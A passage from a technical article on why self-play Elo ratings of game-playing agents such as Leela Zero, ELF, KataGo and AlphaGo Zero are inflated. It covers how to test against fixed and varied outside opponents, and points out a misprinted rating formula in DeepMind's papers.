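The exact size of the factor is therefore uncertain, but the ratings are certainly inflated. If all 1,114 points had carried over, ELF would have won about 2% of its games against network 159, but it won 79.5%.

Results against ELF also depend heavily on how the two programs run. In Facebook's 998-game match, each side had 50 seconds per move on a fast graphics processor, which let ELF make about 80,000 rollouts (search steps) per move. ELF's 98% score implies a gap of 694 points. About a week later, after further Leela Zero promotions, the same ELF network was only 457 points ahead in Leela Zero's own test conditions. Leela Zero had gained little more than 100 points on its inflated scale during that time,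 so the different conditions probably explain much of the change.

Tian and colleagues found that doubling the rollouts makes ELF about 200 points stronger, which is nearly as much as Leela Zero's real gain from May to 30 July. If ELF played with a time limit per move, switching it to a graphics card twice as fast halfway through the series could have hidden nearly all of that gain.

Matches at equal time and at equal search can also produce different results. Vargo played network 157 against ELF with equal time on one graphics card, and ELF won 38 of 60 games, a gap of 95 points. The project's own match had shown a gap of 168. The two results may be compatible, since Vargo's smaller match has an error of about 47 points, but Leela Zero's smaller network also ran faster, which should have helped it at equal time. By 2019, Leela Zero's networks had grown larger and slower than the newest ELF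 network. A participant in the thread with dfan summarised tests in which Leela Zero was weaker at equal time but generally stronger at equal search.

Either condition is valid. Equal search comes closer to measuring what the network has learned, and equal time measures how useful the program is on a particular machine. But a series that switches from one to the other doesn't properly measure either. Combining the 457-point figure from the May match with the 95-point figure from Vargo's would give a gain of 362 points and a factor of about 3, both partly due to the change in conditions.

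### ELF's games in Leela Zero's training

ELF probably stopped being a true outside opponent within weeks. In early May, hydrogenpi7 proposed in the thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that Leela Zero be trained on an equal mix of its own games and ELF's self-play games.

The first signs of a change came soon after. 361points tracked Leela Zero's favourite opening patterns and found a sharp shift around 20 May, when the networks largely stopped playing early corner invasions. Its author suggests ELF as a possible influence but didn't know whether ELF's games had been used in training. By August there was better evidence that they had. A poster in chut's thread pointed to ELF self-play games on the project's server, and a contributor to the *Leela Zero progress thread* described the project as already using ELF data to speed up the 20-block networks.

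The mixing therefore began between early May and early August, most likely in May. None of these accounts includes the number of ELF games the project used, so there is no way to correct for them.

Learning from ELF's games could have taught Leela Zero to handle ELF in particular. In that case, the 221 or 288 points overstate its progress against other players, and the true factor is higher than 4 or 5. The forum member jokkebk suggested a possible bias in the opposite direction. When two players have similar styles, a small advantage may decide more of the games, as it seems to in self-play. If Leela Zero's style was becoming more like ELF's, the stronger ELF would have kept winning often, which would hide some of Leela Zero's progress. The first effect seems more likely to cause a large bias, but ELF's results alone can't confirm that.

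Relying on one opponent would be a problem even without shared training. ELF was bad at ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn to read early. Uberdude linked to a game that Leela Zero won because ELF misread a ladder. A network that learned to steer games into ladders would win more games against ELF without improving much against players who can read them.

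### Running a test against a fixed opponent

The opponent should be close enough in strength that the agent scores between 10% and 90%. Outside that range the matches become expensive:

| Agent's score | Error after 400 games | Games needed for an error of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 300 |
| 75% or 25% | 20 | 400 |
| 90% or 10% | 29 | 840 |
| 95% or 5% | 40 | 1,590 |
| 98% or 2% | 62 | 3,850 |

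Leela Zero began with a score of 7% against ELF, and a score that lopsided takes many games to convert into a precise rating difference. To measure the 221-point gain with an error of 22 points, and so estimate the factor to within about 20%, the project would have needed about 2,000 games in the first match and 760 in the last. An opponent halfway between the two Leela Zero networks in strength would have given the same precision with about 550 games in each match.

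Ideally the opponent loses some games at the start and still wins some at the end. An agent whose win rate against it rises from 10% to 90% has gained about 760 rating points. That range is plenty for the late stages of training, when real gains are small, but a run that starts from random play will pass through it quickly.

The developer then has to keep the opponent's network file, the program that runs it, and the number of search steps or seconds per move unchanged, along with the hardware if the limit is in seconds. The agent's search settings must also stay fixed. If any of these has to change, the agent's earliest version should replay its match under the new conditions, because its old result is no longer comparable with the new ones.

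A name isn't enough to identify the opponent. PyTorch lists ELF v1 as v0 with some extra training, and v2 as a new network. When v1 came out, Leela Zero players called the first two networks ELF1 and ELF2, so "ELF2" in a July 2018 post probably means v1, while "elfv2" in 2019 means v2. The version matters because v1 beat v0 by 265 games to 145, a gap of 105 Elo points. Recording a checksum, a short code computed from the file, identifies which network was used.

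The developer also has to allow for the higher variance of comparing two versions through a third player, which is four times that of a direct match with the same total number of games. If the old version's result is already on record, only the new match has to be played. The variance is then twice that of a direct match, provided each of the two matches is as long as the direct one would be.

Measurements against a fixed opponent usually go wrong because the matches are too small. In 2019 nbc44 tested Leela Zero networks against ELF v2 and posted the results in the thread with dfan. Network 211 won 5 of 27 games and network 213 won 12 of 26. These scores imply that Leela Zero gained 230 Elo points in two promotions, but the standard error of that gain is about 110 points. Other tests that year put the real gain at about 5 points per network.

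### When the opponent always loses

The developer should bring in a stronger opponent before the first becomes too weak, and a sensible time is when the agent scores about 75% against the first. For a while, the same versions of the agent should play both opponents, so that the developer can join the two series and check whether they show the same gain. If they don't, the agent is learning to exploit weaknesses in at least one of the opponents, or it has learned something that works only against one style.

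When Tian and colleagues trained ELF's successor, they tested it against the prototype and two weaker variants of it, one at the level of a strong amateur and one at that of a typical professional. The new network matched the full prototype after about a million training steps and was winning 60% of its games against it by the end. The weaker variants were more useful for measuring progress earlier in training, when the prototype would have won nearly every game. All three opponents came from the same prototype, so they would tend to share its blind spots.

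*AlphaStar Unplugged* uses a more varied set of opponents: the built-in StarCraft II bot, which anchors its rating scale, and six trained reference agents. During training, the researchers test agents only against the bot, because it takes little compute to run, and use the results to tune settings and drop unpromising experiments. Finished agents play all seven opponents on every map. The opponents' ratings stay fixed, and only the new agent's rating is fitted to the results. This avoids the mistake in Leela Zero's graph, because a new agent can't change a reference player's rating.

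The published results also show that when agents beat the bot nearly every time, their win rates against it still separate good agents from poor ones but no longer rank the good ones correctly. The three best reference agents beat the bot 95%, 97% and 98% of the time. Those scores alone would make the third about 160 points stronger than the first, but ratings against the full set reverse the order and put the agent with 95% ahead by 30 points. The bot is no use for rating the final AlphaStar agent, which won every game against it and has a rating of 2,968, nearly 1,400 points above the best reference agent.

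The six trained agents are also limited as opponents because they share an architecture and all started by imitating players in the same set of human games. A new agent built the same way would face six opponents similar to itself and only one true outsider, which is also the opponent it would be most likely to beat every time.

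## Choosing several outside opponents, and what they find

Matches between an agent's own versions can't show which of its skills work only against its own style, or which weaknesses all the versions share. A fixed opponent such as ELF reveals some of this, but only where its play differs from the agent's. A varied group of opponents reveals more, although the rating then also depends on which opponents are chosen.

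### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Developers of Go programs discussed such weaknesses on the Computer-go mailing list in January 2021, in a thread that began with CGOS, a server that rates Go programs by their games against each other (Yamashita, *CGOS source on github*, 2021). David Wu, who wrote KataGo, named ladders as one place where the Elo model breaks down.

A network easily detects the immediate threat in a ladder but has much more trouble predicting how the chase will end, because that depends on the exact position of stones on the far side of the board. The search drops the move early if the network wrongly predicts that the ladder will fail. If the network wrongly predicts that it will work, the search needs thousands of steps to find the error and must repeat them in every line of play that contains the ladder. The network trains on its own search results, so it learns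 very little about ladders when the search misreads them.

Wu saw this trouble in Leela Zero, ELF, MiniGo and SAI, which different teams had trained by AlphaZero's method without giving the network any information about ladders. With tens of thousands of search steps per move, these programs rarely lose a game because of a ladder, and Wu guessed that the weakness lowers their ratings by 20 to 50 points. With a few hundred steps, they do lose games to it. Rémi Coulom, who wrote BayesElo and the Go program CrazyStone, ran a version of CrazyStone that searched only 15 steps per move. It won two games against a late Leela Zero network, both through very similar ladders in the opening.

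Wu's other example was Mi Yuting's "flying dagger", a long, sharp corner opening. Self-trained networks have large blind spots in at least five or six of its variations, and KataGo misplayed it in 2020. KataGo's versions rarely chose the opening against each other, so few training games contained it and the network never learned to judge it. An outside opponent could still force KataGo into it by invading the corner, and KataGo would probably be losing from the start. Wu largely fixed this by starting a share of the training games from positions supplied from outside self-play.

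Such a trap can inflate the measured gain as well as hide a weakness. Wu estimated that in some pairings as many as 30% of games enter the flying dagger. Suppose an outside opponent wins all of those games, and in the other 70% the agent improves from even with the opponent to 400 points ahead. Its total score rises from 0.7 × 50% = 35% to 0.7 × 90.9% = 64%, a gain of 205 points under the Elo formula. If the agent's versions never play the opening against each other, games between them show the full 400-point gain, so the inflation factor is about 2. However strong the agent becomes in other games, it can't score above 70% against this opponent, which corresponds to a 147-point lead.

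### A model with strength and style

An agent can specialise against its own style without having a blind spot. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that if each version beats the last, it also beats all the earlier ones. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game between agents can be split into a transitive part, in which the difference between two agents' ratings determines the result, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others.

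Their simplest cyclic example, the disc game, places every agent at a point on a disc. For two agents on the rim, the result depends on the sine of the angle between them. Adding a general strength s to each agent, and measuring everything in Elo points, gives a small model of self-play:

lead of A over B = s_A − s_B + 100 × sin(angle_A − angle_B)

The angle represents playing style. An outside opponent at the centre of the disc has no pronounced style, so the sine term is zero and only strength matters.

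If every version is as strong as the one before but has a style rotated 30 degrees further, each leads its predecessor by 100 × sin 30° = 50 Elo points and scores 57% against it.

| Version | Chained rating | Lead over version 0 | Lead over outsider at the centre | Lead over outsider with version 3's style | Lead over outsider with version 9's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | +100 |
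| 3 | 150 | +100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 300 | 0 | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| 9 | 450 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 600 | 0 | 0 | −100 | +100 |

The chained rating climbs 600 points while the score against the central outsider stays at 50%. A direct match between versions 12 and 0 would show that training had come full circle. But if training stopped at version 3, a direct match would show it leading version 0 by 100 points, even though the agent had not improved against the central outsider.

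A single outsider with its own style can make the gain look too large or too small. Suppose each version also gains 20 points of general strength, so that it leads its predecessor by 70 points. By version 6 the chained rating has risen 420 points, but the true general gain is 120. Tests against the outsider that plays like version 3 show a gain of 320, and tests against the one that plays like version 9 show a loss of 80. These results average 120, which gives an inflation factor of 420/120, or 3.5. The main reason to use several opponents is that the effects of their styles partly cancel, and the spread between their results shows how far off any one of them could be.

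*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examined nine games and found a strong transitive dimension in each, with cycles that are widest at middling skill and narrower towards perfect play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games on Lichess, with the most cycles at the ratings where most people play. Self-play can also produce cycles. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, reports one among successive AlphaZero-style agents from the same training run.

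If cycles narrow with skill, they should matter less for very strong agents, but they don't vanish. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle among three Go programs. Two were variants of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other with a policy network, which proposes moves. The third was Zen, which was developed separately. The value variant won 70% of its games against the policy variant, the policy variant won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value variant. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

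In the Computer-go thread, uurtamo objected that nobody should adapt a rating system to the eccentricities of particular players. Dan Schmidt replied that ratings exist to predict results, and that one number per player can't do so when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Extra numbers for each player's style, as in the disc model, would make such results predictable, but they take many games to estimate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested eight sets of real results, and all eight violated the Elo model. In several sets, including tennis and StarCraft, where players averaged about 50 games or fewer, plain Elo still predicted the next game better than a rating with extra numbers. The rating with extra numbers did better in a Hearthstone set with 27 players and over 4,600 games each. A self-play evaluation usually looks more like the Hearthstone set, with a few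 dozen versions and thousands of games each, so extra numbers are worth trying.

### When self-play understates a gain

Self-play can also understate an improvement. *Issue with self play testing* (CRoberson, May 2018) describes a change that made the chess engine Ares better at recognising a certain type of attack on the king. The new version gained 28 points against the old one, mostly by making attacks that the old one didn't recognise. But the old version never made such attacks, so the new version's better defence went untested. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large.

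Other forum members answered that self-play usually overstates gains. Evert gave the reason: a different opponent may not share the old version's blindness, and the new attacks then earn less. Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different opponents. Suppose the attack is worth 28 points against an engine that can't defend against it and nothing against one that can, and the defence is worth 28 points against an engine that attacks this way and nothing otherwise. The change would then gain:

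- 56 points against an engine that makes these attacks but can't meet them;
- 28 points against one that can do both, the same as in self-play;
- nothing against one that can meet the attacks but never makes them.

CRoberson's doubling therefore requires a rather unusual opponent, and the post gives no results against outside opponents to test it. The example does show that the gain against other opponents can be larger or smaller than the gain in self-play. Another engine author, cdani, tested every change to Andscacs against both its previous version and Stockfish, and often found that a change helped against one and hurt against the other.

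### When the pool changes the rating

A large pool of outsiders isn't a fixed measure either. Coulom learned this by reconnecting CrazyStone to CGOS after about three years. The old entry, CrazyStone-18.04, was rated 4,065, while the new one settled at 3,618, nearly 450 points lower. Coulom found that both used the same neural network and hardware. Some software details had changed, but Coulom expected the new entry to be equal or slightly stronger.

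Coulom suspected that the drop came from programs leaving the server. An older generation, which chose moves by playing out many random games, used to beat the even older GNU Go easily and lose easily to the neural-network programs. Once that generation was gone, the network programs' ratings depended on games played directly against GNU Go, and those ratings didn't rise as high.

Here is an example of how this can happen, with invented numbers. If a middle program scores 95% against GNU Go, and a network program scores 95% against the middle one, each gap is about 511 points, so the network program is rated 1,023 points above GNU Go. The formula then predicts that it will lose to GNU Go about once in 360 games. If it instead loses once in 100, because of an occasional misread ladder or a crash, their direct games imply a gap of only 798 points. Removing the middle program therefore lowers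 the network program's rating by 225 points, even though its play hasn't changed.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who maintained the server, thought the disappearance of Zen might have had a similar effect. Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo had each dominated the pool in turn, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero. Yamashita had seen the same problem in professional shogi, where women mostly play other women. The strongest woman's rating was 1,578 when calculated from all games, but 1,286 when games between women were excluded.

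Yamashita tried the obvious repair of treating the two CrazyStones as one player. The merged player was rated 3,778, but the ratings of the other old programs barely changed. Coulom concluded that the Elo model fit this data too poorly for any easy fix.

An agent can also have different ratings in two pools at the same time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each move and let it play without searching ahead. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against bots. If both ratings were on one scale, the 596-point difference would mean an expected score of 97% for the higher-rated player.

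Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations without testing them. Humans resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network chances to waste a win, which sometimes happens because it rates many moves as equally winning. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do. Recalibrating the ratings could address only the second explanation, because the other two describe real differences in how the network performs against each kind of opponent.

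### Choosing the opponents

The developer first needs opponents whose weaknesses differ from the agent's, and a different program may still share them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also won 3.5% of its games against ELF and 6.1% against Leela Zero without training against either. A player that amateurs can beat should practically never win those games, so KataGo, ELF and Leela Zero evidently share a weakness.

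An opponent trained to exploit an agent shows that there is a reliable way to beat it and how badly the agent can lose to someone who finds it. An average rating can't show this, because the ordinary opponents in a pool may never find the weakness.

It makes sense to choose opponents that learned to play in different ways. In Go, for example, the pool could include an AlphaZero-style program, a program with ladder information built in, a network trained on human games and some human players. A larger pool doesn't have to require more games. If 2,000 games between near-equal players are split among eight opponents, each match of 250 games has an error of about 22 points, but the average over all eight has an error of about 8, the same as for a single match of 2,000. Comparing the gains measured against two different opponents is harder. Each gain rests on two matches, so the difference between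 the gains has an error of about 44 points, and only a difference of about 90 points or more would stand out.

**Bridging players** are close enough in strength to both ends of the pool to win and lose games against each. The CrazyStone drop suggests keeping them for as long as the ratings are in use. They make the scale stable but not necessarily correct, because comparing the two ends through a middle player means adding two rating gaps, which fails in the same way as adding the gaps between successive versions. Some direct games between the ends are still needed to check whether the sum matches the results. An old agent that rejoins the pool unchanged from time to time is also a good control, since a shift in its rating means the pool has changed.

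Greg Strong, another engine author in CRoberson's thread, tested almost exclusively against eight other engines and rotated them from time to time. Rotating opponents keeps a developer from tuning an engine to the same few, but each replacement also changes the rating scale. The results stay comparable if the developer replaces one engine at a time, with the same overlap as when replacing a single fixed opponent.

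**Sampled starting positions** help when a few opening traps decide too many games. Wu suggested sampling many positions from around move 20 of professional games and having programs play each one twice, with colours reversed. Making the programs choose their opening moves more randomly helps less, because a program can favour a losing line so strongly that it still rarely deviates. Wu expected sampled positions to give a smoother measure of general strength, but considered them a smaller remedy than a good mix of long-running opponents. Sampling doesn't keep ladders out of the games, since they can come up from any starting position.

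This remedy also changes what the test measures. An agent that plays into a losing opening in 30% of its real games will look better when every test game begins after the opening. A developer who wants to know how the agent will do from the normal starting position should also report its results from that position.

### Nash averaging

Near-copies in a pool are another problem. If a server hosts twenty versions of Leela Zero, a program that does well against Leela Zero gets twenty good results for one skill. Nash averaging, the method Tian and colleagues used to find a decline in ELF's training, is meant to remove this effect. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues introduced it in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*.

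Suppose a pool has one player that always chooses rock, one that always chooses paper and two that always choose scissors. To keep the leads finite, the winning choice wins only 99% of the time, which gives a lead of 798 points. Each row below shows one player's lead over the others. The plain average weights all four columns equally, including the player's own.

| Player | Over rock | Over paper | Over scissors 1 | Over scissors 2 | Plain average | Nash average |
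|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −798 | +798 | +798 | +200 | 0 |
| Paper | +798 | 0 | −798 | −798 | −200 | 0 |
| Scissors 1 | −798 | +798 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors 2 | −798 | +798 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock looks 400 points better than paper, even though paper beats it 99% of the time, only because scissors is in the pool twice. Nash averaging instead weights the opponents using a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of players that no other mixture beats on average. Rock breaks even against this mixture only if paper has the same weight as the two scissors players combined, and paper breaks even only if rock has that same combined weight. So rock and paper each get one third of the weight, and the two scissors players share the remaining third.

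The two scissors players can split their third in any way without upsetting the balance. The method picks the most even split (formally, the equilibrium with the highest entropy), so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Rock's average lead is then

1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−798) + 1/6 × 798 + 1/6 × 798 = 0

and the other players also come out at 0. A third scissors player would change the weights to 1/9 each for scissors and leave every average at 0. In the Computer-go thread, Brian Lee used the same example to recommend the method for CGOS, which had many near-copies of a few programs.

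Nash averaging has drawbacks. If one player beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every player's rating depends only on results against it. The weights can also change sharply after a small change in the results, for example when a player that was part of a cycle becomes just strong enough to beat all the others in it. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that the method is only as good as its data. In a pool of only an agent's own versions, it can correct for near-copies and cycles, but it can't detect a weakness that all the versions share, because the table of results doesn't show it.

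### Two evaluations from 2026

*ShuttleArena*, the badminton study, compares two ways of choosing training opponents over five training runs. Its fixed pool contains 30 versions of one agent, saved every 200,000 training steps up to 6 million. When the agent trained mostly against its newest versions, its rating levelled off at about 3 million steps. When it then switched to a broader selection of past versions, its rating kept rising until 5 or 6 million.

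Broader training probably made the agent more versatile, since it faced more styles. But the later training drew 70% of its opponents from the agent's history, and the test pool came from the same kind of history, so some of the additional gain may come from practice against the test opponents or similar ones. Testing against an outside agent would help settle this, but none was easily available. The obvious candidates were models built from records of professional matches. These models work with shot types and landing places instead of simulated flight, and the study argues that a match would partly test the software translating between the two.

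The study instead compared the agent's behaviour with 4,055 rallies from professional singles. The agent's shots landed in broadly similar areas, but its rallies were shorter and it moved closer to the net after its shots. This comparison can reveal odd habits that don't show up in a rating, but it doesn't measure how many points the agent would lose against a human because of those habits.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) had thousands of outside opponents available for *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid and see only the area near their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current self and using no human games. A fixed version then played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of 1,147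 games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings.

The results against humans, grouped by their rating on the site, show how the agent did across the field:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and above | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

This table is more informative than the total of 82.5%, because the site's matchmaking determined how often each opponent appeared. One player, Mithraaaa, played 249 of the 1,147 games, so a weakness specific to that player could have raised the total noticeably. The agent also had a winning record against each of the other 23 opponents it met at least ten times, so narrow specialisation is an unlikely explanation. Counting games up to 20 September, it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

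Straka and colleagues also recomputed every player's Elo rating from 173,776 ladder games. The agent came first by 137 to 156 points, depending on K, the number that sets how far one game moves a rating. K had a much larger effect on how certain that lead was. When they resampled the days of play, another player was rated level with or above the agent in 0.3% of cases with K at 10, in 6% with K at 20 and in 25% with K at 40, where a rating reflects only about the last ten games.

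For comparisons during training, Straka and colleagues used separate ratings from tournaments between saved versions, and they warn that ratings from different tournaments aren't comparable. In one such comparison, a version with network parameters averaged over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training led the latest version by 65 points on average after the early stages. They suggest that averaging preserves skills against styles the agent no longer meets in self-play. If so, the benefit against outside opponents might be larger than 65 points. The ladder results can't confirm this, because only the averaged version played there.

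The ladder results, though strong, don't give an inflation factor, because they measure how well one version plays against humans and the factor compares two gains. To calculate the factor, an earlier version would also have to play the same ladder under the same conditions, ideally in the same weeks so that both versions faced the same pool.

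## Tying the scale to known players: AlphaGo Zero

A developer without access to a public ladder can still place a program on the human scale by linking it, through other programs, to people with known ratings. DeepMind did this for AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program, which learned from random play without human games. Its researchers knew that self-play inflated the programs' ratings, so they fixed several older programs at known ratings and included results against human professionals. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is therefore not a purely internal number from self-play, as people sometimes describe it. These outside links make the lower part of the scale much more reliable than the upper part, where AlphaGo Zero sits.

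### How DeepMind calculated the ratings

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) compared AlphaGo Zero with three earlier versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master has the same network design, training algorithm and search method as Zero, but it started by learning from human games and also uses hand-designed features.

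The researchers ran a tournament at 5 seconds per move between these programs and AlphaGo Zero's "raw network", which plays its preferred move without searching ahead. They fitted the ratings with BayesElo, keeping AlphaGo Fan and three older programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at their ratings from an earlier DeepMind paper. They also included the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, and explain that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

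| Player | Rating | Published results against humans | In the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 60–0 online | Not listed |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 8–2 against Fan Hui | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 | None | – |

The ratings in the paper's training curves come from different games. The researchers fitted them to evaluation games between successive versions of AlphaGo Zero, at about 0.4 seconds per move, and played further games against baseline programs with anchored ratings. The curves are therefore closer to a self-play rating than 5,185 is, though they aren't based only on self-play.

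AlphaGo Zero used its 55% promotion gate to choose which version would generate the next batch of training games. Leela Zero's developers later added up the winning margins from their gate matches to get a rating, but DeepMind did not. AlphaGo Zero's gate matches may still be among the evaluation games used to compute its training curves, since both used about the same thinking time. If so, lucky promotions could have raised the curves somewhat, but not the final rating of 5,185, which comes from a separate tournament.

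The researchers also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings to maximise its results in self-play. This could have affected the final rating, because settings that work well against the same network may be less effective against other players.

### A misprint in the formula

Anyone who tries to check these ratings with the formula in the paper will get the wrong answers. Silver and colleagues print the chance that player a beats player b as

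p = 1 / (1 + exp((rating_b − rating_a) / 400))

where exp means a power of e, about 2.718. For a 200-point lead, this gives 62%. But the caption of their rating chart says that 200 points correspond to 75%, close to the 76% given by the usual Elo formula, which uses powers of 10.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the earlier DeepMind paper (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), has the same mismatch. Its printed formula gives a 64% chance of winning for a 230-point lead, while its caption gives 79%, which is correct if the formula uses powers of 10.

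BayesElo uses powers of 10, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula, not the ratings. A match between AlphaGo Zero and Master supports this. Zero won 89 of 100 games, which is close to the 87% score expected from its 327-point lead with powers of 10 and well above the 69% expected with the printed formula.

A formula that uses e should divide the rating difference by 174 instead of 400. The correction makes a large difference when the gap is wide. AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the usual Elo formula gives AlphaGo Lee about one win in 4,100 games, while the printed formula gives it one in 38.

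### At most fifteen human games

The scale's link to human ratings comes from the 2016 paper. Silver, Huang and colleagues fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, the figure on a public list of professionals, and added his ten games against AlphaGo to the results of a tournament between programs. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones. That 8–2 score implies a lead of 241 points, and AlphaGo's fitted rating was 3,140, or 232 points above Fan Hui's.

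Those ten games determine every program's rating relative to humans. The rating difference estimated from them has a standard error of about 137 points. If Fan Hui had won one more game, the whole scale would have been nearly 100 points lower. Counting the informal games also matters, because the formal 5–0 score alone gives no finite rating difference without a prior. Fan Hui's formal games allowed each player an hour plus extra time, while the programs had 5 seconds per move when they played each other. Silver, Huang and colleagues say they ignored such differences and call the comparison approximate.

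The 2017 fit included at most 15 games against humans, ten with Fan Hui and the five that AlphaGo Lee played against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Fan's rating was already fixed and Fan Hui played no other program, so his games could only change the estimate of his own rating.

The Lee Sedol games help determine AlphaGo Lee's rating only if the fit also used a known rating for Lee Sedol. Without one, the fit could match the 4–1 score at any rating for AlphaGo Lee by adjusting Lee Sedol's. Silver and colleagues list four programs as anchors but give no rating for Lee Sedol. A table in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018) puts top humans at about 3,600. If Lee Sedol had that rating, a 4–1 score would put AlphaGo Lee at about 3,840, with a standard error of nearly 200 points. The published rating of 3,739 is within one standard error of that estimate.

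Even if Lee Sedol's rating had been fixed, his five games against AlphaGo Lee would have had limited influence on the program's rating. AlphaGo Lee is rated 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, so it should win about 97% of their games. By the p × (1 − p) rule, 100 games between the two programs provide three to four times as much information about AlphaGo Lee's rating as the five games against Lee Sedol. If self-play bias affects the tournament games, a few games against humans can correct only part of it.

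AlphaGo Zero's raw network has a better-supported rating than the complete program. The raw network is rated 3,055, close enough to AlphaGo Fan to win about three games in eight, so games between them measure the difference well. The complete program is rated 2,041 points above Fan and should lose to it about once in 127,000 games. Direct games against the anchors are therefore nearly useless for rating the complete program, so its rating depends on its results against Master and on Master's results against weaker programs.

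### What supports the 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee

The fit includes no games between humans and Master or Zero. Any correction for self-play bias therefore applies only up to AlphaGo Lee, and the 1,446 points between Lee and Zero come from games between programs.

| Step | Rating gap | Weaker program's predicted wins | Published even-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan to Lee | 595 | 1 in 32 | None |
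| Lee to Master | 1,119 | 1 in 628 | None |
| Master to Zero | 327 | 1 in 8 | Zero won 89–11 |

Zero's lead over Master is well measured. Zero won their match 89–11, which implies a lead of 363 points with a standard error of about 56, consistent with the tournament's 327. The match gave each player two hours, while the tournament allowed 5 seconds per move, so the lead evidently isn't due to fast play. But Master is closely related to Zero, and a skill that works only against this kind of program would raise Zero's score in both the match and the tournament.

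The 1,119 points between Lee and Master are much harder to check. No player in the tournament was rated between Lee's 3,739 and Master's 4,858. The 2016 paper printed a table of win rates for its tournament, but the 2017 paper gives only ratings. When the gap is this wide, a single upset can change the estimate considerably. One win for Lee in 628 games against Master would imply a gap of 1,119 points, while two wins would imply about 1,000.

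If Lee won no games, the gap would depend on BayesElo's prior, which pulls ratings together. By rough extrapolation from Coulom's 338 points for ten straight wins, a gap of 1,119 would take more than a thousand straight wins, or fewer than a hundred with a prior one-twentieth as strong. A participant in the TalkChess thread *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)* suggested testing this weaker prior because BayesElo seemed to compress rating differences. The prior could therefore have made AlphaGo's gaps too small, even as self-play bias made them too large. Nobody can tell which effect was bigger without knowing the number of games and the strength of the prior.

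The AlphaGo Zero that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 was a smaller version that had trained for three days. The program rated 5,185 had a network twice as deep and trained for about 40 days, so the match doesn't measure its lead over AlphaGo Lee. A 100–0 score shows with 95% confidence that the smaller version's lead was at least about 607 points, but it sets no upper limit. The forum table lists the smaller version at 4,350, only 611 points above AlphaGo Lee.

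Human results give a loose but independent check on the step from Lee to Master. Master won 60 games in a row against humans, which implies with 95% confidence that it would lose less than about 5% of games against such opponents, a lead of at least 516 points. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol implies a lead of 241. If Lee Sedol and Master's opponents were equally strong, Master gained at least 275 points against humans, compared with 1,119 in the tournament. Because 275 is a minimum, the inflation factor for this step could be as high as 4, or there could be no inflation. Even the upper figure is uncertain, because the estimate from the five-game match has an error of nearly 200 points.

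### Three stones between versions

DeepMind also described the gaps in handicap stones. In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones needed for an even contest measures the difference in strength. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, relayed figures from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. By those figures, AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give Fan three, and Master was three stones stronger than Lee.

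Handicap stones seem to offer a way around the Elo scale, but the number of Elo points per stone varies. In the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi used ratings read off Silver's chart to estimate each stone between Lee and Master at about 366 points. On KGS, an online Go server, a rank is about 230 points for strong amateurs. In the published ratings, the three-stone gap between Fan and Lee is 595 points, or 198 per stone, and the three-stone gap between Lee and Master is 1,119 points, or 373 per stone.

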